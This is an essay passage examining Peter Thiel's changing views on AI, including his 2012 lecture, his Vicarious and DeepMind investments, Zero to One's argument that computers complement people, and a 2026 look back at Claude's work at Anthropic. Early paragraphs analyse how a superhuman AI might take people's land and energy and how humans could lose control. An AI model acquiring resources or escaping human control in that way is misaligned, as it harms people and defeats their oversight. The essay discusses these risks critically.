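Thiel doubted that Ricardo's argument would hold in such a case. He asked whether it would make sense for an AI that could do "3000x what humans can do across everything" to trade with us at all. He said that humans don't trade with monkeys or mice. He thought the Luddites might be partly right in extreme cases.

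Read literally, his example does rule out trade. An AI that is exactly 3,000 times better at every task gives up as much B for each A as a person does, so neither side gains by specialising. But an AI's advantage is very unlikely to be the same at every task. If it varies, some trade benefits both sides however large the advantage is, so its size alone can't explain why an AI would stop trading with people.

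The time the AI spends dealing with people could explain it. If arranging, checking and waiting for each hour of human work takes the AI more than 0.3 seconds, it does better to make everything itself. This is more likely when the AI's advantage is bigger, because trade then saves it an even smaller fraction of its time.

Competition for resources is a more worrying explanation. Suppose the land and energy that support a person for an hour could run the AI for one second. In that second the AI could make about 0.83 B, more than three times its gain from trading with the person. It would be better off taking the resources, or outbidding people for them. This fits Omohundro's prediction that self-improving AIs would tend to acquire resources. Ricardo's theory assumes that both sides respect each other's property. Thiel's comparison with mice is most apt here, because people can't make contracts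 with mice and can take whatever mice have.

Thiel then described the problem as a battle over control. He thought most technology gives people more and more control over the world, and that AI would too, until it becomes superhuman "and we lose control altogether". People might end up creating a supercomputer in the cloud "that calls itself Zeus" and throws lightning bolts at them. He thought most other technologies carried no such risk of a sudden loss of control.

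When Thiel answered Bill Joy in 2007, all the dangers he named came from people who might misuse technology. In 2012 he described a danger that came from the machine itself and would exist even if a free country with good intentions built the machine. This was much closer to what the institute feared, but Thiel did not explain how people would lose control or what they could do to keep it.

### An unregulated frontier

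Immediately after this warning, Thiel discussed how to make money from AI. He compared it with biotechnology, which most investors preferred, and said AI had three advantages: engineers have more freedom to design software than to alter living things, few people were working on AI, and nobody regulated it. He said a new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion to develop, while someone could start on AI in a basement for perhaps a million dollars. Anyone making smallpox or Ebola in a basement would get into trouble, but with AI, "Nobody will come after you." He suggested that politicians and bureaucrats might lack the imagination to regulate it.

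Thiel did not connect this advice with his warning about control. Governments stop people from making smallpox at home because one mistake could kill many others. If superhuman AI could end human control, the same reasoning applies to AI, and the lack of oversight is part of the danger as well as an advantage for the investor. The advice and the warning are compatible if strong AI was still far off, because rules would then have hindered harmless work. The stagnation thesis could also reconcile them, since someone who believes that regulation has stifled everything except computing will be reluctant to regulate computing too.

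Thiel was unsure when AI would arrive. He said it might still be too early, and that software might become so complicated that adding code makes it worse. But he also said that if computing power began to double faster than every 18 months, something like AI might be only a few years away.

### The question about danger

Three guests then joined the class. Eric Jonas ran Prior Knowledge, a company that used statistical methods to find patterns in data. D. Scott Brown (the name given in the notes) had co-founded Vicarious, which wanted to build general intelligence based on the principles of the human brain. Bob McGrew directed engineering at Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel had co-founded. According to the notes, Thiel asked them "the key existential question in AI: how dangerous is this technology?"

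Jonas said he spent much less time thinking about this than about when his company would start making money. He accepted that a human-like mind running on a computer might not care about human welfare, but thought the laws of computation would limit what it could do. He worried more for the next generation than for his own. Later he added that people who spend too much time on such questions may not be the ones who build AI.

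Brown argued that intelligence is separate from moral judgment and from having a will. An AI might only answer questions about facts, which would make it a neutral tool whose effects depend on its user. But if intelligence and morality are separate, a machine can also be extremely capable and have terrible goals, which was the institute's main concern. And a company whose machine answers questions well has a strong commercial reason to let it act on the answers.

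Thiel summed up both men's view as "it will all fundamentally work out." Brown agreed, but said developers should treat the work with the reverence they would give "to building bombs or super-viruses." He expected gradual gains in a few areas, which would give society time to adjust. McGrew said Palantir was not trying to build strong AI, but that ordinary computers could be dangerous too, so the company worked with privacy lawyers and civil liberties advocates. The notes record no further question from Thiel on the subject. He pressed the guests harder on whether strong AI would ever arrive, given that people in the 1980s had thought it was close.

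### Thiel's AI investments

Thiel had invested in Vicarious, one of the companies he was questioning, through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. The firm had led Vicarious's first institutional funding round, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012). It invested again in August 2012, when Vicarious raised $15 million. In the press release from Good Ventures (2012), Thiel said Vicarious was bringing closer a future where computers "perceive, imagine, and reason just like humans". The release names the co-founder as D. Scott Phoenix, apparently the person Masters's notes call Brown, and says he had earlier been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund.

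Thiel's investment in DeepMind, a London company that also aimed at general intelligence, began at the Singularity Summit. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the August 2010 Summit, mainly to meet Thiel, according to Hodson. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. Hodson puts the investment at £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

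That investment alone was larger than the roughly $1.6 million that MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation, so more of Thiel's money went into building general AI than into making it safe. The two sums don't measure how much he cared about each cause, because he could expect a return on an investment and none on a gift. By the time Google bought DeepMind for a reported $600 million in January 2014, Founders Fund held about 27% of the shares, more than any single founder. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* values that stake at about $164 million.

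In 2012, a commenter in the LessWrong thread noticed that Thiel was funding both kinds of work. The commenter thought he was hedging his bets, which seemed "at the very least" inconsistent for someone concerned about human extinction. Another suggested that he might be gathering information. A donor who doesn't yet know which approach matters most can support several, learn from them, and give larger sums later. Investing in DeepMind did give Thiel's firm an inside view of the company, since his colleague Luke Nosek sat on its board, although the founders always held a majority there.

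If Thiel was gathering information about danger, it does not seem to have guided his decisions about DeepMind. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others would. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

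## Computers as partners: the argument of Zero to One

Blake Masters's notes on the Stanford course circulated so widely that he and Thiel revised them into *Zero to One*, published on 16 September 2014. *Zero to One* distinguishes two kinds of progress: globalization, which means copying what works and takes the world from 1 to n, and technology, which means inventing something new and takes it from 0 to 1. In 2008 Thiel had written that investors had no choice but to bet on globalization. He now wrote that technology matters more, because spreading today's methods to billions more people would ruin the environment.

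The book deals with AI mainly in one chapter, "Man and Machine", which is about whether computers will take people's jobs.

### Why computers would not replace people

In the first half of the chapter, which *Notes on Complementarity* reprints, Thiel called computers "complements for humans, not substitutes". This idea, complementarity, is that computers and people are good at different things and so gain more by working together than by replacing each other. Thiel began by noting that computers had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and the best player of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, and were driving cars in California. He disagreed with both the futurists who welcomed such machines and the Luddites who feared them, because both groups expected better computers to replace workers.

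Thiel contrasted computers with foreign workers, who compete with Americans for both jobs and goods. Many foreign workers will do repetitive work for very low pay. According to the theory of comparative advantage, trade still brings gains, but Thiel pointed out that these are largest when the two sides differ a lot. As for goods, when millions of Chinese people buy cars, Americans pay more for petrol.

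Thiel argued in *Zero to One* that computers compete with people for neither jobs nor resources. People can form plans and make decisions in complicated situations but are bad at handling huge amounts of data, while computers are good with data but bad at planning and deciding. Computers also consume nothing except a little electricity, which he wrote they are "not even smart enough to want".

Thiel's main evidence that people and computers have different abilities was a Google system with 16,000 processors, which in 2012 learned to identify a cat with 75% accuracy after scanning 10 million thumbnails of YouTube videos. He wrote that an average four-year-old can do this flawlessly, while a cheap laptop beats the smartest mathematicians at some tasks. He concluded that people and computers are "categorically different", not just more or less powerful than each other.

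The example shows what computers were bad at in 2012, but the argument depends on their staying bad at it. Google's system had learned to pick out cats from images that the researchers had not labelled. This ability was new, and other researchers soon improved on it. In February 2015, five months after the book came out, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with 5.1% for a trained person.

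Thiel had used a similar premise in the 2012 lecture to reach a more worrying conclusion, that a superhuman AI might be too strange for us to understand. In the book, he argued that the difference between computers and people makes them good partners. In 2012 he had also compared an AI trading with humans to humans trading with mice. The book reversed this and put humans in the stronger position, saying that we don't trade with computers any more than "with livestock or lamps".

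### PayPal, Palantir and the missing workers

Thiel's best example of complementarity came from PayPal, which was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud. The company wrote software to stop it, but after an hour or two the thieves would notice and change their tactics. Human analysts were harder to fool, but they couldn't check every payment. So PayPal rewrote the software to flag the most suspicious payments and left the final judgment to the analysts. Thiel credited this combination with keeping the company in business. He also told the story in a Financial Times article, "Robots Are Our Saviours, Not the Enemy", which Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* (2014) quotes at length.

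Thiel co-founded Palantir on the same principle. In *Zero to One*, he described the CIA as run by spies who favour people and the National Security Agency as run by generals who favour computers. Palantir's software was meant to combine the two approaches by searching large amounts of data and flagging patterns for an analyst to interpret. According to Shortform's *Humans and Technology*, a summary of the chapter, Thiel reported that government analysts had used the software to uncover insider trading and child pornography rings, and to warn of insurgent attacks in Afghanistan.

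These examples show that people and software can do better together than apart, but they don't show how many people will still have jobs. The economist Brad DeLong raised this problem in his reply to the Financial Times article. Suppose PayPal has a million payments to screen. If software approves 999,000 of them and passes 1,000 to an analyst, that analyst does work that would once have taken a thousand people. The software complements the one analyst and substitutes for the other 999. At PayPal those 999 jobs probably never existed, since the company might have failed before it could hire so many people. At a bank that already employed a thousand screeners, the same software could eliminate 999 existing jobs.

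DeLong also doubted that the remaining analyst would be well paid. In the 1840s Manchester's factories had the highest labour productivity the world had seen. But their workers' wages depended on what those workers could earn elsewhere, and for many the alternative was digging potatoes in Ireland. If a thousand people want the analyst's job and have no good alternative, the employer can pay little however much the analyst produces. DeLong accepted that machines had created more jobs than they destroyed from about 1850 to 1970, and that this might happen again. He objected that Thiel's whole argument was a bet that it would, and "not a bet he examines".

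### Strong AI as a lottery ticket

Complementarity assumes that computers stay worse than people at some important things. Thiel also considered what would happen if they didn't. He wrote that technology is supposed to "reduce the role of chance in our lives", but he compared strong AI to a "cosmic lottery ticket". Winning would bring utopia, while losing would mean that people were replaced for good by something like Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films.

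Thiel granted that strong AI might be possible and that it might kill everyone, but he thought it was too far beyond existing technology to worry about in the 21st century. He considered replacement by computers a worry for the 22nd. In *Zero to One* he added that "indefinite fears about the far future" shouldn't stop people from making definite plans today.

Zero to One repeats the 2012 lecture's warning about losing control, but weakens it by comparing loss of control to losing a lottery. The metaphor leaves out the possibility that people who design an AI can affect its goals, as a lottery player can't affect the draw. That possibility was the reason for the Singularity Institute's work and for giving money to it.

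The metaphor is also strange for this book, because in an earlier chapter, "You Are Not a Lottery Ticket", Thiel warned readers that people who think they are playing the lottery have already prepared themselves to lose.

Thiel's decision to set strong AI aside depends entirely on his forecast, which he did little to support. In 2012 he had said that something like AI might be only a few years away if computing power began to double faster. Two years later he put the worry off by more than eight decades, although image recognition had improved quickly and Google had just bought DeepMind. Someone 90% sure that strong AI would not arrive before 2100 would still have had reason to prepare for the 10% chance that it would. Thiel had made much the same point to Bailey in 2007 with his example of a communist revolution.

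### What he said outside the book

Thiel's other statements from the same months suggest that he still thought AI was dangerous. On 11 September, five days before the book came out, he answered a question on Reddit about how AI might change society and how people could make good changes more likely. In his answer, which *Some Peter Thiel miscellany* reprints, he said AI was "still a fair ways off", but he called questions about work secondary to political questions such as "will AI be friendly?" He compared its arrival to aliens landing on Earth, when nobody would ask about the economy first. He didn't say how people could make AI friendly. "Man and Machine" is mostly about the economic question that he ranked second.

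On 29 September the radio host Tom Ashbrook asked Thiel about the book's scenario of human extinction. According to WBUR's *Transcript* (2014), Thiel listed technologies that could lead to a world-destroying war, and then "a worrisome scenario with artificial intelligence" if it became too dangerous. He said he was no techno-utopian and that nuclear weapons, for example, had not made the world better. But he quickly moved on to scarcity, which he thought made conflict much more likely, and said only new technology could overcome it. He was returning to his stagnation thesis and treating slow progress as the more pressing danger.

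He was most direct in a talk at Boston University in December, when someone asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk, his former PayPal colleague. Thiel said AI was unlikely to happen soon, so he didn't worry about it as much. But he called it a "tail risk" and said it was probably the only technology he would find worrying, since nobody had "a clue as to how to make it friendly".

The book's subject and audience therefore explain its reassuring tone better than a change of mind about the danger does. Thiel was writing a guide for people starting companies, so he had little reason to dwell on a problem that no startup was going to solve, and he wanted readers to feel that the future was theirs to build. He had, however, changed his mind about the timing, or at least become more willing to say that AI was far away. He gave an even longer timeline when discussing jobs. In February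 2015 he said that robots threatening American middle-class jobs was like science fiction and "might happen in 100 years, maybe never", according to CNN Money's *Peter Thiel* (2015).

### Definite optimism

Thiel's general reason for wanting people to put distant fears aside drew on the way he classified attitudes to the future. In the book he sorts them by whether people expect the future to be better or worse, and by whether they think they can know and shape it. Definite optimists expect a better future because they have a specific plan to build it, as the engineers of the Apollo programme did. Indefinite optimists expect things to improve but don't know how, so they go into finance or law and keep their options open. Thiel thought this outlook had dominated the United States since 1982, when a long rise in share prices began. Definite pessimists, such as China's leaders in his account,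 prepare for a bleak future they think they can foresee. Indefinite pessimists, whom he saw in Europe, expect decline and wait for it.

A vague dread of AI would be a form of indefinite pessimism. It gives no guidance on what to do, and it may discourage people from building things that would help. Thiel thought this mood was already widespread. He complained to Ashbrook, and again to Steadman (2014) in the interview *Peter Thiel*, that Hollywood only makes films about technology that destroys things. On the radio he named *Terminator* as an example, although he had based his own picture of strong AI gone wrong on it.

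But definite optimism also supports working on AI safety. The way to deal with an indefinite fear is to work out how a machine might go wrong and what would prevent that, which the institute Thiel funded was trying to do. He told Simonite (2014), in *Technology Stalled in 1970*, that he was less optimistic than Kurzweil, who wrote about the Singularity as a force of nature, "whereas I think we make a cultural decision to develop technologies." On that view, people can also decide how carefully to develop them.

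One of Thiel's examples shows careful planning. In the late 1940s, a schoolteacher named John Reber proposed two huge dams across San Francisco Bay. The Army Corps of Engineers tested the plan on a 1.5-acre scale model and found technical problems, and nobody built the dams. Thiel admired how seriously people had taken a bold plan from an outsider. They had also taken the possibility of failure seriously enough to test the plan before building anything.

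In a 2019 review of *Zero to One*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that bold plans might look reliable only because we hear about the ones that worked. If a thousand founders each make ten yes-or-no guesses at random, about one will get all ten right and look like a visionary. Alexander doubted that this explained someone like Musk, who had built several successful companies. The objection matters more for strong AI than for startups, because when startups fail, investors lose money but others can try again, while a single failed plan for strong AI might leave nobody alive to do so.

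In *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (Bloomberg View, 2014), the columnist Virginia Postrel disputed Thiel's history, arguing that mid-20th-century Americans were not confident about technology. Time magazine warned in February 1961 that automation was wiping out jobs. At least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* featured threatening or out-of-control computers. A majority thought the Apollo programme was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the Moon landing. In her view, people had believed in progress because their own lives kept improving, with vaccines, air conditioning and clothes that needed no ironing, and she wrote that Thiel's grand vision "leaves out consumers".

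Postrel's examples weaken Thiel's case for ignoring AI risk, though she was not writing about that subject. Americans worried about automation and murderous computers and still went to the Moon, so fear of a technology evidently doesn't have to stop people from making ambitious plans.

### The forecast and the advice by 2026

Thiel's forecast about timing was wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this under human supervision, so it had not replaced the company's researchers. But Thiel was forecasting when replacement would become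 a worry, and he was off by about 75 years. Claude's role in building better AI is also a step towards the feedback loop that Good described.

His claim about jobs is harder to judge. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, much as PayPal's analysts reviewed the payments that software had flagged. This is the kind of partnership Thiel predicted. The figures don't show whether companies will end up employing more or fewer programmers, so DeLong's question remains open. But they do undermine his reason for expecting the partnership to last. He said that people, unlike computers, could form plans and make decisions in complicated situations, and leading research requires both.

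The claim that computers hardly compete for resources is also much less convincing now. Companies that train and run large AI models bid against other buyers for electricity, land and memory chips. Although computers have no desires of their own, their use can therefore raise prices for everyone else, as Thiel said Chinese motorists had done.

Chess shows how a partnership between people and computers can end. Bob McGrew of Palantir praised human-computer chess teams in Thiel's 2012 class. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any help they liked. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments in 2005, against grandmasters who also had computers. For some years such teams did better than programs playing alone. Then the programs improved until people had little to add, and in 2017 a program called Zor won a freestyle tournament without human help. Today, a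 person who overrules a top program will usually choose a worse move.

In most work, unlike in chess, people also have to decide what counts as success. A programmer who can no longer improve Claude's code may still be needed to say what the code should do and check that it does so. This gives people a reason to stay involved after they lose their advantage in skill, but it differs from the book's reason and applies only while they can still judge the results.

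Thiel's business advice was better than his forecast. He told founders to ask how computers can help people solve hard problems, instead of looking for problems that computers can solve alone. This was sensible in 2014, because a company can sell unreliable software much sooner if a person checks the output. But he also predicted that the most valuable companies would all follow this advice, and Anthropic and OpenAI became two of the most valuable technology companies by trying to build general AI that can do much of the work itself. Thiel had seen that opportunity earlier than most investors. His fund had invested in DeepMind, which had the same goal, and sold its stake eight months before Zero to One came out.
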